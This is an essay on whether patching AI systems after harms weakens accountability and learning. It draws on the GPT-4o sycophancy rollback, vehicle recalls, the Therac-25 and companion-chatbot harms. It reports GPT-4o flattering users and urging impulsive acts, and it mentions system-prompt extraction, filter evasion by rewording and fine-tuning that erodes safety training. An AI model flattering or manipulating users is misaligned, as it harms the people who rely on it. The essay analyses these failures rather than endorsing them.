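# Does treating AI harms as patchable bugs weaken accountability and learning?

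## What it means to patch an AI system, and what the other responses are

In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, finished updating the software in 3,067 driverless cars because some of them had driven past stopped school buses, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Such an update is a patch, meaning that the maker changes a product to remove a fault while keeping it in service. Makers of chatbots, driver-assistance systems and recommender systems (software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees) often respond to harms the same way.

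People disagree about whether treating AI harms as patchable bugs weakens accountability and learning. Critics fear that companies handle serious failures as version updates when those failures should lead to compensation, a new design or a ban, and that a company stops asking why it failed once it has shipped a fix. Defenders regard fast repair as the best safety tool. Others accept repair as long as someone outside the company checks it. Much of the argument concerns bug framing, which means describing a harm as a technical fault to fix rather than a wrong to answer for. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "bugs" among the barriers to accountability in computing in 1996, as Cooper, Laufer and colleagues note in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

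### Faults in code and faults in learned models

In ordinary software, a programmer writes each instruction. Suppose a pharmacy program prints the wrong dose for children who are exactly two years old because someone typed "less than" where the rule required "less than or equal to". A colleague can enter the same age, see the error recur, trace it to the line, correct the sign and keep a test that will fail if the error comes back. Cooper and colleagues point out that faults in conventional code also surface unpredictably once separate systems run together in the real world, but even then there is code to search, and a person wrote it.

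A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works differently. It calculates which word is likely to come next using billions of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets them by adjusting them gradually over enormous quantities of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to read the weights directly. Barez, Wu and colleagues write that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn, and that attempts to read the weights have lagged behind what the models can do.

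A model's behaviour comes from its training, as one well-documented failure shows. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training process. Developers take a model that has already learned from a mass of text, train it further on examples of ideal answers, and then have it write responses to prompts. Several reward signals rate those responses, and the procedure makes highly rated ones more likely in future. For the April update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,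 which had been limiting flattery. The fault lay in the balance among these changes and signals rather than in a line of code that could be corrected, and the company offered even that diagnosis as an early assessment.

Learned models also make mistakes when nothing has gone wrong in this sense. Cooper and colleagues imagine an image classifier for skin cancer that is right 94% of the time. It will misjudge about six patients in a hundred even when it performs exactly as its tests predicted. A developer can retrain it to lower the error rate, or to move the errors from one group of patients to another, but cannot trace a particular missed tumour to a bug the way the pharmacist's programmer can. Most AI products combine a model with hand-written code, and some harms do start in that code.

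### Five kinds of patch

The shallowest repair is to edit the system prompt, the plain-language instructions that a developer places before every conversation and that users do not normally see. This takes hours. OpenAI finished releasing the April update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night without changing the weights. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, found that the old prompt had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. That comparison was possible only because a ChatGPT user had extracted both versions from the chatbot. An OpenAI employee at first attributed the trouble to the system message, but within days the company's fuller account attributed it to training, which suggests that the easiest place to apply a patch may not be where the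 fault lies.

Anyone with access can test an edited prompt by asking the model the same questions before and after the edit, provided they know about it. OpenAI conceded that it had not announced the April update in advance and that its release notes gave too little detail. Instructions may also change a model's behavior less than they appear to. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) added the line "Generate safe responses" to several openly available models and found that it only marginally reduced toxic output. A similar line about fairness did little to reduce gender bias.

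Their own proposal also leaves the weights unchanged, but instead of a sentence it puts a short string of learned numbers, equivalent to about fifty words, in front of the user's text. They trained the string first to make the faulty model imitate a safer model's answers, then to make it favour those answers over its own. For one model, the string was 0.003% of the model's size. It cut toxicity substantially on prompts not used in training, and brought gender bias close to the level of a model that they had retrained to reduce that bias, using a published method. The method needs a safer model to copy, so it spreads a solution that somebody has already found.

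A filter is a separate program that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it recognises as dangerous. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how AI companies should handle incidents after release, gives the examples of code that looks like malware and the genome sequences of viruses. Developers can add or tighten a filter without retraining the model, but the model can still produce the dangerous text when a user words the request in a way the filter misses. In one of the proposal's scenarios, users find such wordings faster than the company can close the gaps, until it takes the model off the market. Judging a filter requires measuring both how much harmful material it misses and how much harmless material it blocks, and the first measurement goes out of date as attackers adapt.

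Further training changes the model's weights. It costs more, since it needs computing power, fresh data and a long round of checks. Arif and colleagues write that vendors typically release major versions once or twice a year, though OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first twelve months. Because the same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, a change aimed at one fault can disrupt something else. *Deployment Corrections* also notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on people's preferences, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, warn that a customer who trains a model further for an innocent purpose, even on harmless data, can undo its safety training and will probably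 not notice.

It is hard to tell whether such a repair has worked. Fraser and colleagues repeated a safety test while varying details of the set-up that should not matter, and the results varied surprisingly widely. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that conclusions about how further training affected a model's safety could change with the test and the evaluator used to score it. Some of their models responded to safety questions with incoherent text, which automated evaluators score unreliably. So if a company publishes a better score after a patch without giving details of the test, outsiders have little evidence that the patch worked.

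A rollback returns users to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI began one on the Monday after the prompt edit and took about 24 hours to complete it, to keep the service stable. Users lose the update's improvements and get back the earlier version's flaws. Success is relatively easy to judge because people already know how the earlier version behaves. But a rollback does not change the process that produced the bad version. In OpenAI's case, that process included pre-launch tests that generally looked good but did not check for sycophancy, and a decision to launch even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* therefore listed further work, including changes to training techniques and more guardrails.

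A developer can also leave the model alone and limit who may use it, how much, or for what. *Deployment Corrections* lists blocks on particular users, caps on hourly requests, bans on high-stakes uses and restrictions on the other software a model may operate. While Waymo worked on a fault that could let its cars drive into closed construction zones, it restricted them from freeways, according to an NHTSA recall letter. After another fault, which could take cars into standing water, the company tightened its weather limits and had the interim change on every affected vehicle by 20 April 2026, but NHTSA still required it to describe the final remedy. Limits can take effect at once, and outsiders can check them more easily than any change to a model, because they can see whether a car is on the freeway. The fault remains, however, and the danger returns when the limit is lifted unless someone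 has repaired the fault by then.

### Heavier responses

All of these measures act on the product. Compensation goes to the person hurt and may leave the product unchanged. Legal liability usually depends on fault. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in giving three conditions for fault: the act caused the harm; the actor, by intention or negligence, made harm inappropriately likely; and the harm that occurred was of the kind the act made likely. Under strict liability, which governs some products, the injured person need not show fault. A penalty, such as a fine, punishes the maker for its conduct and may not give the victim any money.

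Redesign changes what a system is for, what it optimises or whom it serves. It may involve the same engineering as further training, but with a different aim. OpenAI would be correcting a behaviour if it reduced the weight on thumbs-up ratings until its chatbot stopped flattering users. To redesign the system, it might stop training for users' approval altogether because it had decided that approval was the wrong goal for a chatbot people confide in. Lawyers make a related distinction between a design defect, which is a danger in the way the maker intended the product to work, and a manufacturing defect, which is a mistake in making it.

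Withdrawal takes the product or feature out of use. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model, after three days because it made things up. *Deployment Corrections* observes that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it, and warns that companies may hesitate more once hospitals or power firms build on their models. Sudden removal could then itself cause serious harm. The paper also lists harsher steps, from deleting a model to a moratorium on re-release until an independent review approves it. Prohibition means that a legislature, court or regulator forbids the product or some use of it, and the maker cannot lift the ban by announcing a new version.

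The legal name of a response can mislead people about how substantial it is. In US vehicle law, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect together with a free remedy, which may be only a patch. A company can also combine responses, for example by changing its software this week and paying damages next year. The dispute is about cases in which a patch is the only response.

### Accountability and learning

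The political scientist Mark Bovens had public bodies in mind when he devised the most widely used account of accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did to the forum, which can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI product, this means settling who answers (the developer, the firm that deployed it, a named executive), for what (the injury itself, or the decision to release), to whom (a court, a regulator, the people hurt) and with what consequences. Cooper and colleagues, who adapt Bovens's account to machine learning, speak of an enforceable obligation.

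Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. They may be formal, such as fines and civil remedies, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Transparency alone is not enough, since it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. OpenAI's account of the sycophancy failure was candid and admitted that launching had been the wrong call, but the company addressed it to the world at large and chose what went into it. By contrast, an official at NHTSA, which has the power to order a recall, emailed Waymo on 24 November 2025 to ask whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin school district had requested, and whether it had put a software fix in place (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

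Accountability in this sense differs from liability to compensate, and Nissenbaum advised keeping them apart. A company can settle a claim without explaining anything, or be made to give a regulator a full explanation without paying the victim.

Learning, by contrast, concerns whether the organisation is less likely to fail again. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, two American scholars of organisations, distinguished two kinds in 1978, in a passage reproduced on the reference page *Chris Argyris*. Single-loop learning corrects an error so that the organisation can carry on with its present policies and objectives. Double-loop learning corrects an error by changing the underlying norms, policies or objectives. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, illustrates single-loop learning with a thermostat, which turns the heat on and off to hold a room at 68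 degrees but cannot reconsider that temperature. Suppose a company launches a new AI model whenever test users like it. After a bad launch, adding one more test while keeping that rule would be single-loop learning, and giving up the rule would be double-loop learning. OpenAI announced elements of both in May 2025, when it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its checks and committed to blocking launches over testers' misgivings even when the user numbers looked good. The technical depth of a patch doesn't show which kind of learning has taken place, because months of retraining towards an unchanged goal is still single-loop, while a one-line edit can follow from a change of policy.

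A practice may serve accountability but damage learning, or the reverse. Bovens counts learning among the purposes of accountability, because the prospect of sanctions gives people a reason to look for better ways of working and others in the same position can learn from public proceedings. He also warns that too much emphasis on policing integrity can produce a proceduralism that hampers reflection. Argyris observed that errors in organisations become much harder to identify and correct when some person or department is going to get into trouble. After a heavy fine, for example, engineers may become careful about what they write down. A confidential review with no risk of punishment may uncover the real cause without the family of the person hurt ever hearing it.

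In the United States, the agency that investigates the cause of a transport failure is separate from the one that can order a fix. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation of Waymo's school-bus incidents in Austin to determine their probable cause and issue non-binding safety recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which had already opened a defect inquiry into the same series of failures, can compel a recall.

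## The case that patching weakens accountability and learning

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum argued that one reason software makers seldom answer for the harm their software does is that people had come to see bugs as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues recount that Nissenbaum counted modelling and design errors as bugs, along with coding errors, and that programmers described them all as "natural hazards of any substantial system". If bugs are natural hazards, nobody has to answer for them. The people they injure are merely unlucky, and everyone else accepts the injuries as a consequence of "a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable".

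Critics of patching build on this idea. They want companies to repair faults, but they object when companies treat the matter as settled once the repair is made.

### Four barriers, and two replies

Developers can escape blame for bugs partly because software has lacked clear standards of negligence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A court can compare a surgeon's conduct with what competent surgeons do. Without a similar standard for programmers, an injured person may be able to show that a program contained an error but not that anyone was careless. The word "bug" may also do harm. Gotterbarn (2001), in *Informatics and Professional Responsibility*, complains that it directs attention to finding the flaw and away from how the flaw got into the program or how to keep similar ones out of the next. One of Gotterbarn's examples is a major US telephone outage in 1991. Someone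 had changed three lines in a signalling program of several million lines, and nobody tested the change because it looked insignificant.

Nissenbaum listed three more barriers. One is "many hands," meaning that many people contribute to a system. The designer who made a careless choice is rarely the person whose action set off the accident, so it is hard to find one person who was at fault and also caused the harm. Another is "ownership without liability," in which companies claim full property rights over their software but disclaim responsibility for it in the terms of service. Cooper and colleagues add that some companies also cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to examine their systems.

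The remaining barrier is the habit of blaming the computer. Even some people training to build computer systems do this. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates, and six of them consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. More recently, after an outcry over images generated by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, a user asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology". It produced one that blamed a failure in safeguards and promised a review by xAI, and news headlines treated the text as if it came from the company. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that the apology contained no information, because Grok cannot investigate anything.

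Szolovits (1996), in *Sources of error and accountability in computer systems*, replied to Nissenbaum in the same issue of *Science and Engineering Ethics*. *Opening the sources of accountability*, a later reply in *First Monday*, accepts much of Nissenbaum's diagnosis but divides bugs into two classes. In the first, everyone agrees on what the program should have done, as when it mismanages its memory and crashes. Careful reviewers can usually find these errors by reading the code, so the programmers who make them deserve a high level of accountability. In the second, the program meets a situation that its designers never imagined. An American early-warning system once mistook radar reflections from the rising moon for a Soviet attack because the designers' model of the world did not include such reflections. Laboratory tests compare a program with its designers' model, so only use in the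 real world fully exposes these errors.

The essay concludes that strict liability, which Nissenbaum had recommended, would be unjust for software. It proposes published source code, sensible licences and a standard of care that developers impose on themselves.

This distinction helps the defenders of patching, since some faults appear only in real use, and a company can repair those only after release. But nobody has written down what a chatbot should do in every conversation, so a large share of a learned model's errors belong to the class that the essay treats leniently, and the exception could end up covering most cases. The leniency also ends once a company receives the first report of a harm, because it can no longer claim that nobody imagined it.

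### Statistical error as the new bug

Cooper and colleagues, with Nissenbaum as a co-author, extended the argument to machine learning in 2022. They write that calling certain errors "bugs" may have been an obvious ploy to dodge blame in 1996. The excuse has since become more plausible, because learned models make some errors even when they work as intended.

Cooper and colleagues use a skin-cancer classifier that is right 94% of the time to show how a developer can excuse a mistake. If the model misses a patient's tumour, the developer can answer that it performed as promised. If the patient objects that an average does not explain this particular mistake, the developer can call it a bug. If the patient rejects that too, the developer can return to the error rate. Cooper and colleagues argue that the error rate is itself the result of human decisions, because people chose the data and the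 model and decided that 94% was good enough for use on patients.

Developers can use chance as an excuse in the same way. They usually shuffle a model's training examples, and a different order can make a surprising difference to how well a tumour detector performs. Cooper and colleagues note that researchers have studied this effect too little and often attribute it to the randomness of machine learning. Developers can measure the variation before release by training the model several times, so a bad result need not be a matter of luck.

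Some errors begin with the decision to build a classifier at all. Researchers have trained models to identify criminals from their physical features. Such a model may score better than chance on a test, but neither that score nor a higher one after retraining would justify the premise that physical features reveal criminality.

Cooper and colleagues also give an example that weakens the more pessimistic versions of their argument. Many computer scientists responded to discriminatory outputs by developing training methods that cope with biased historical data, rather than dismissing the outputs as unavoidable, and they came to expect other developers to deal with the problem too. So describing a harm in technical terms does not always end inquiry. It can raise the standard of care, and errors that were once excused may later count as negligence. However, that change took a whole field several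 years of work, much more than one company's patch involves.

### Repairing the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the machine, and only eleven were in use. Leveson and Turner (1993) trace the repairs in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, as does Leveson (1995) in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to a book on software safety.

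The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about a hundred times stronger at a target, and a filter absorbed much of the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam, and three microswitches reported its position to the computer. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received a huge dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without giving any justification.

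The first repair followed an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure and found nothing wrong with the microswitch, but the company assumed the switch had failed momentarily. It changed the design and claimed the machine was now 100,000 times safer.

Leveson and Turner suspect that this figure came from multiplying probabilities. Suppose a microswitch fails once in 100,000 uses. If an accident now requires that failure as well as those it required before, and the failures are independent, the calculated risk falls by a factor of 100,000. But the calculation covers only accidents that involve a switch failure. If software can also cause an overdose, with probability *s*, the total risk is roughly *s* plus the risk from the switches, and improving the switches can't bring it below *s*.

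After Hamilton, several groups, including Canada's radiation protection bureau, recommended adding a potentiometer to measure the turntable's position. AECL did not include one in its repair plan until 1987. In the meantime, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a patient's radiation burn, and AECL did not investigate. Leveson writes that the company's evidence that the machine had not caused the burn included the 100,000-fold improvement it had calculated for its earlier repair. AECL had therefore used a repair of the wrong part as a reason to dismiss the Yakima report.

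On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, mistakenly typed "x" for X-ray and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, and showed a substantial underdose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did after such a pause. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months after the treatment.

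AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly told the hospital that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical fault. An independent engineering firm looked for one and did not find it, and the hospital resumed treatment on 7 April. A second patient at Tyler also died from an overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, did much of the work that exposed the software error.

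Software repairs came next, under a corrective action plan that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed. In January 1987, while the plan was still under discussion and hospitals were following interim instructions from AECL, a different software error caused a second patient at Yakima to receive an overdose. AECL proposed what an internal FDA memo calls a "simple software fix". In the memo, the director of the FDA's radiological products division accepted that the plan would probably correct the Tyler faults but expressed no such confidence in the machine as a whole. The FDA already knew of two more problems: some editing keys could switch on the beam, and the program could replace a very low dose with another value without notifying the operator.

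On 10 February 1987 the FDA declared the machine defective, demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment. The stoppage lasted until August. At a meeting in March, hospitals asked for an independent evaluation of the software. AECL's quality assurance manager replied that this "might not be possible", and said two outside experts had reviewed the program but was unable to name them. When AECL later submitted test results for its repair of the editing bug, an FDA reviewer found that they appeared to show the repair had failed. The company explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

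The final plan, in July, combined software corrections with hardware protection. One new circuit measured the radiation and, regardless of the software, shut off the beam after a single pulse if the level was unsafe. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote that the agency could not be certain that anyone had found every software problem, but was confident that the new features would prevent catastrophic results. The Therac-20 supports that confidence, because its software contained the same error that had killed the patients at Tyler, but its hardware interlocks had kept the error from injuring anyone.

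Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software flaw as it came to light did not make AECL's Therac-25 safe, and warn that "there will always be another bug". They recommend designing a system so that a single error cannot kill someone, and then looking for organisational as well as technical causes. They also observe that the Therac-25 was unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. Most accidents involving computers begin with requirements that omit something or mishandle some condition, so the code may do exactly what its programmers intended.

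### Bad patches or bad investigation?

A defender of fast repair can read the same history as a failure of investigation. AECL changed the microswitch without knowing the cause of the accident, so its failure is weak evidence about repairs that follow a correct diagnosis. Much in Leveson and Turner's account supports this reading. Investigators at first looked only at the hardware, and the machine had too little memory to keep many records of what it did. Leveson and Turner write that the first telephone call from a hospital physicist in Georgia should have led to an extensive investigation, and that the first lawsuit certainly should have. A company that kept good logs and looked into early reports might have found the software errors much sooner, and a quick patch would then have protected patients.

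This reply is strong but incomplete. Besides being a symptom of poor investigation, the microswitch change gave AECL something to cite when the first Yakima report arrived. Even a perfect investigation of the Tyler accidents might have stopped at the editing error and missed the different error that caused the second Yakima overdose. In June 1987, under pressure from the FDA, AECL prepared a new safety analysis and identified four potentially hazardous subsystems that the repair plan at the time did not cover. Finding them required examining the whole machine.

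Still, the Therac-25 case cannot show how much of the harm came from patching and how much from complacent managers. It concerns one company and a handful of machines that kept poor records. A firm that can read the logs of thousands of cars and update them all within days is in a different position. The case does show that treating a repair as evidence of safety can mislead people who have not established the cause.

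Critics also disagree among themselves about blame. Leveson and Turner say that attributing an accident to human error is not very helpful, because nearly every contributing factor is a human error. Gotterbarn objects that Leveson's approach leaves the Therac-25 deaths as "accidents" for which nobody is responsible, and cites Nissenbaum's warning against accepting "agentless mishaps". Gotterbarn would hold several people responsible to different degrees, without searching for a single culprit whose guilt clears everyone else. That would leave room for an inquiry into the whole system, but it might not make engineers more willing to speak frankly to it.

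### Products that cannot work

AECL's machine could treat cancer once it had proper safeguards, but some AI products have no working version to restore. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examines 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. The cases were selected from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had helped to compile. The paper sorts the causes into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures that emerge after release, and false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do.

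A patch may well fix an engineering failure or a weakness that appears in use, but it cannot make an impossible task possible. Raji and colleagues cite software that claims to infer people's character from their appearance, though no plausible connection exists between the two. A company could keep releasing new versions of such a product, each with a better test score, without bringing it any closer to working. In their view, a product that does not work "does not deserve its spot on the market" and has no benefits to weigh against its harms. A software update also doesn't correct an exaggerated claim for customers who have already relied on it.

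Fixing a product also does nothing for the people it has already hurt. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Raji and colleagues describe one man, Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy and was cleared by the state only two years later. If the state had fixed the program the day after accusing him, later claimants would have benefited, but Russell would still have needed someone to reverse the decision and compensate him for his losses.

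The 283 cases cannot show how common useless products are, because the researchers chose them for having failed. The cases also predate ChatGPT, and better models may be able to do tasks that were impractical in 2021, so the argument is strongest where the data do not contain the answer. Raji and colleagues concede that even there, claims that a task is impossible sometimes rest on contested philosophical grounds.

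### Harms that grow out of normal use

A chatbot companion can work as intended and still do harm. Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, criticise what they call the safety narrative, in which companies treat the harms of human-like chatbots as malfunctions or user errors and respond with technical adjustments and disclosures. They argue that the features that make a chatbot seem like a person also hold users' attention, which lets the company extract more value from each conversation. The harm builds up as the user grows more attached, a process they call "harm creep". Someone who talks to a companion app every night instead of seeing friends is using it as intended, so an engineer who searches the logs for a faulty reply may not find one.

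Maeda and Buening go further and suggest that safety measures may make matters worse. When companies try to give a chatbot a personality in line with good values, users may become more attached to it, while responsibility for the outcome shifts to those users. This is the "safety theater" of the title. Maeda and Buening want external monitoring and limits on companies' incentive to profit from attachment. In *Anthropomorphism as Social Affordance*, Maeda (2025) raises the problem of many hands, arguing that the remedies offered after severe harms involving companion apps, including suicides, fail to account for all the people whose choices make a chatbot seem alive, from its designers to its users.

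Some users' experiences fit part of this account. Participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of AI companion platforms, described feeling stigmatised by safety interventions and distressed by suddenly losing a familiar companion or model. These reports show that safety measures can cause harm, but not that they deepen attachment, which is the more ambitious claim. The reports also raise a problem for anyone who would withdraw these products instead of patching them, since withdrawal takes a companion away too.

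Other researchers think engineers can control harm creep. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) adapts Maeda and Buening's idea into five stages. A user first treats the system as a tool, then attributes thoughts and feelings to it, adapts to its apparent social role, becomes emotionally attached and finally lets it displace human relationships. The paper's program estimates the user's stage from the conversation and plans several replies ahead. It allows a type of reply only if at least one continuation would keep the risk of reaching a harmful stage below a set limit under every user model it considers. In simulations where protective replies had only a weak effect, this planning reduced harm and remained about as useful as a filter that remembers earlier turns.

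Picano and Niyato's result weakens the claim that no technical change could address a relational harm. But their simulated users move between stages by rules the researchers set, and real people may not follow those rules. Somebody must also choose the limit on risk, and a company that earns more from attached users has a reason to set it high. Maeda and Buening want outsiders to constrain that incentive.

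### The argument in steps

The strongest version of the critics' case combines claims about how people and companies behave with a claim about what companies owe to those they hurt:

1. When people think an error is unavoidable, they do not make anyone answer for it. This is empirical.
2. Companies often describe AI harms as errors of that kind and respond with a patch alone. This is empirical.
3. A patch reduces the pressure to look for deeper causes, because the visible problem has gone and the company can point to the repair. This is empirical.
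4. Some harms come from a product's purpose, its business model or an impossible task, and a patch that leaves these unchanged cannot remove them. This is partly a matter of definition, but how many harms are of this kind is an empirical question.
5. Companies take less care before release if they can patch later and seldom pay for the harm. This is empirical.
6. After a patch, therefore, related harms will tend to recur, and the company will correct individual errors without questioning its goals. This is a prediction, and evidence can refute it.
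7. A company at fault owes the injured person an explanation, and often compensation, even if it has since repaired the product. This is a moral claim, which no success rate for patches can settle.

From these steps critics conclude that serious AI harms should lead to liability, redesign or withdrawal more often than they do.

The argument that patching weakens learning depends heavily on whether a patch reduces the pressure to investigate further. If engineers usually go on to find out why a fault arose and change their methods as a result, this argument loses most of its force. The argument about accountability would still stand, though it would be much weaker if courts and regulators regularly pursued companies after a patch was released.

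## The case that fast repair makes systems safer

Defenders of fast repair argue that every unrepaired copy of a faulty system can hurt someone else while a court works out who is to blame or engineers redesign the product. They also argue that a company's inquiry does not end with a patch. In their view, a company learns a great deal about how its system fails by watching people use it, and engineers report more mistakes when they do not fear punishment.

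### An update reaches almost every car

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to stop drivers from misusing it. The remedy was an over-the-air update, a software patch sent over a network, so owners did not have to visit a workshop. Tesla began notifying owners on 10 February 2024 and had remedied 89.7% of the cars by the end of March. By the end of 2025 it had remedied 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). By mid-2026 Tesla had also remedied 99.3% of the 1.85 million cars in another recall, for software that could fail to detect an unlatched hood, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

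Recalls that need a workshop visit get a much smaller share of cars repaired. US law does not oblige owners to have a recalled car repaired, and many never do. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers recalls from 2010 to 2022. Thirteen major makers, not including Tesla, had remedied 61% of their recalled vehicles by the fifth quarterly report. At the same stage, Tesla had remedied 98.4% of the cars in its Autopilot recall. Age may explain some of the gap, since older cars change hands and stop going back to the dealer. But even among recalls from 2018 to 2022 in which no vehicle was more than about three years old, the rate was 84.1%. Tesla had about 32,000 cars left to repair, whereas in a recall of the same size a rate of 84.1% would leave about 323,000 and a rate of 61% about 792,000.

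In *Vehicle Safety* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identifies five main reasons that owners skip recall repairs: inconvenience, not knowing about the recall, doubting that the defect is dangerous, a shortage of parts and the age of the car. NHTSA officials told GAO that over-the-air recalls have very high completion rates because owners have to do so little. A software update can reach someone who has moved and never received the recall letter, which GAO found to be a common problem among people with low incomes. It also needs no spare parts. When makers recalled Takata air bags, which have killed 27 people in the United States, they ran short of replacements, and NHTSA had to decide which cars should get them first.

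However, a completion rate measures how many vehicles received an update, so it can't show whether the update worked. NHTSA cannot verify the number of repairs that manufacturers report, and its count of remedied vehicles includes those that a manufacturer inspected and found to need no repair. NHTSA went on to investigate whether the Autopilot update reduced misuse.

If all cars are equally dangerous, a remedy that reaches a share *r* of them and removes a share *e* of the danger in each removes *r* × *e* of the total danger. A perfect workshop repair that reaches 84.1% of cars therefore removes 84.1% of the danger. An update that reaches 98.4% of cars does better only if it removes more than about 85% of the danger in each. If the workshop repair reaches only 61% of cars, the update does better if it removes more than about 62%.

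Defenders of fast repair can reply that many recalls involve no such trade-off. If new software would fix the fault, sending it over the network is better than installing it in a workshop, and if the first update is too weak, a second can follow just as quickly. The trade-off matters when the alternative is new hardware, such as the circuit that finally protected Therac-25 patients whatever the software did. A company may then prefer an update because it is cheaper, and can point to a completion rate near 100% even if the update removes less of the danger than new hardware would.

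A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has even more control than a carmaker, because it can change the model for every user without touching their devices. It cannot do this with a model whose weights it has published, because other people keep their own copies.

### Failures that appear only in use

A company can patch only the faults that someone has found, and AI developers argue that they cannot find them all before release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains how the company came to this view. OpenAI used to think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person, would arrive in a sudden leap. On that assumption, developers should practice for the leap by treating weaker systems with more caution than their power seems to require. OpenAI therefore at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model,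 for fear of malicious use.

OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If each system resembles the last, developers can learn how to make the next one safe by studying how people use and misuse the current one. The company calls this "iterative deployment". It also argues that gradual releases give the rest of society time to adapt.

The argument is strongest for rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Testers who sample a million conversations have about a 90% chance of missing it, while a service that handled a hundred million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. Users also create situations that no tester imagined, just as the designers of the American early-warning system did not anticipate the rising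 moon. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) states that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." It describes how the company paused limited internal use of a model after failures its tests had missed, then restored access after adding new tests and safeguards.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's account of its approach, arguing that it biases OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If Brundage reads it correctly, the policy fits poorly with the reasoning behind it, because when tests cannot reveal every danger, clean results before release are weak evidence that a model is safe.

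Another risk of learning from release is that the first sign of a fault may be an injury to someone who never agreed to take part in a test. Developers can reduce this risk by starting with a few trusted users or a restricted setting and widening access as they learn. OpenAI mentions both kinds of limit as options for models whose risks would otherwise be unacceptable. Some failures found after release were also visible earlier. For example, OpenAI's expert testers had misgivings about the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release.

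OpenAI has since found a way to learn more before release. It takes recent conversations between users and an older model, replaces the older model's reply with one from the new model, and checks the new replies for bad behaviour. The company tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing details that could identify users. It predicted how often its models would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour and compared the predictions with what happened in use. It registered the predictions in advance for one model and made them retrospectively for the others.

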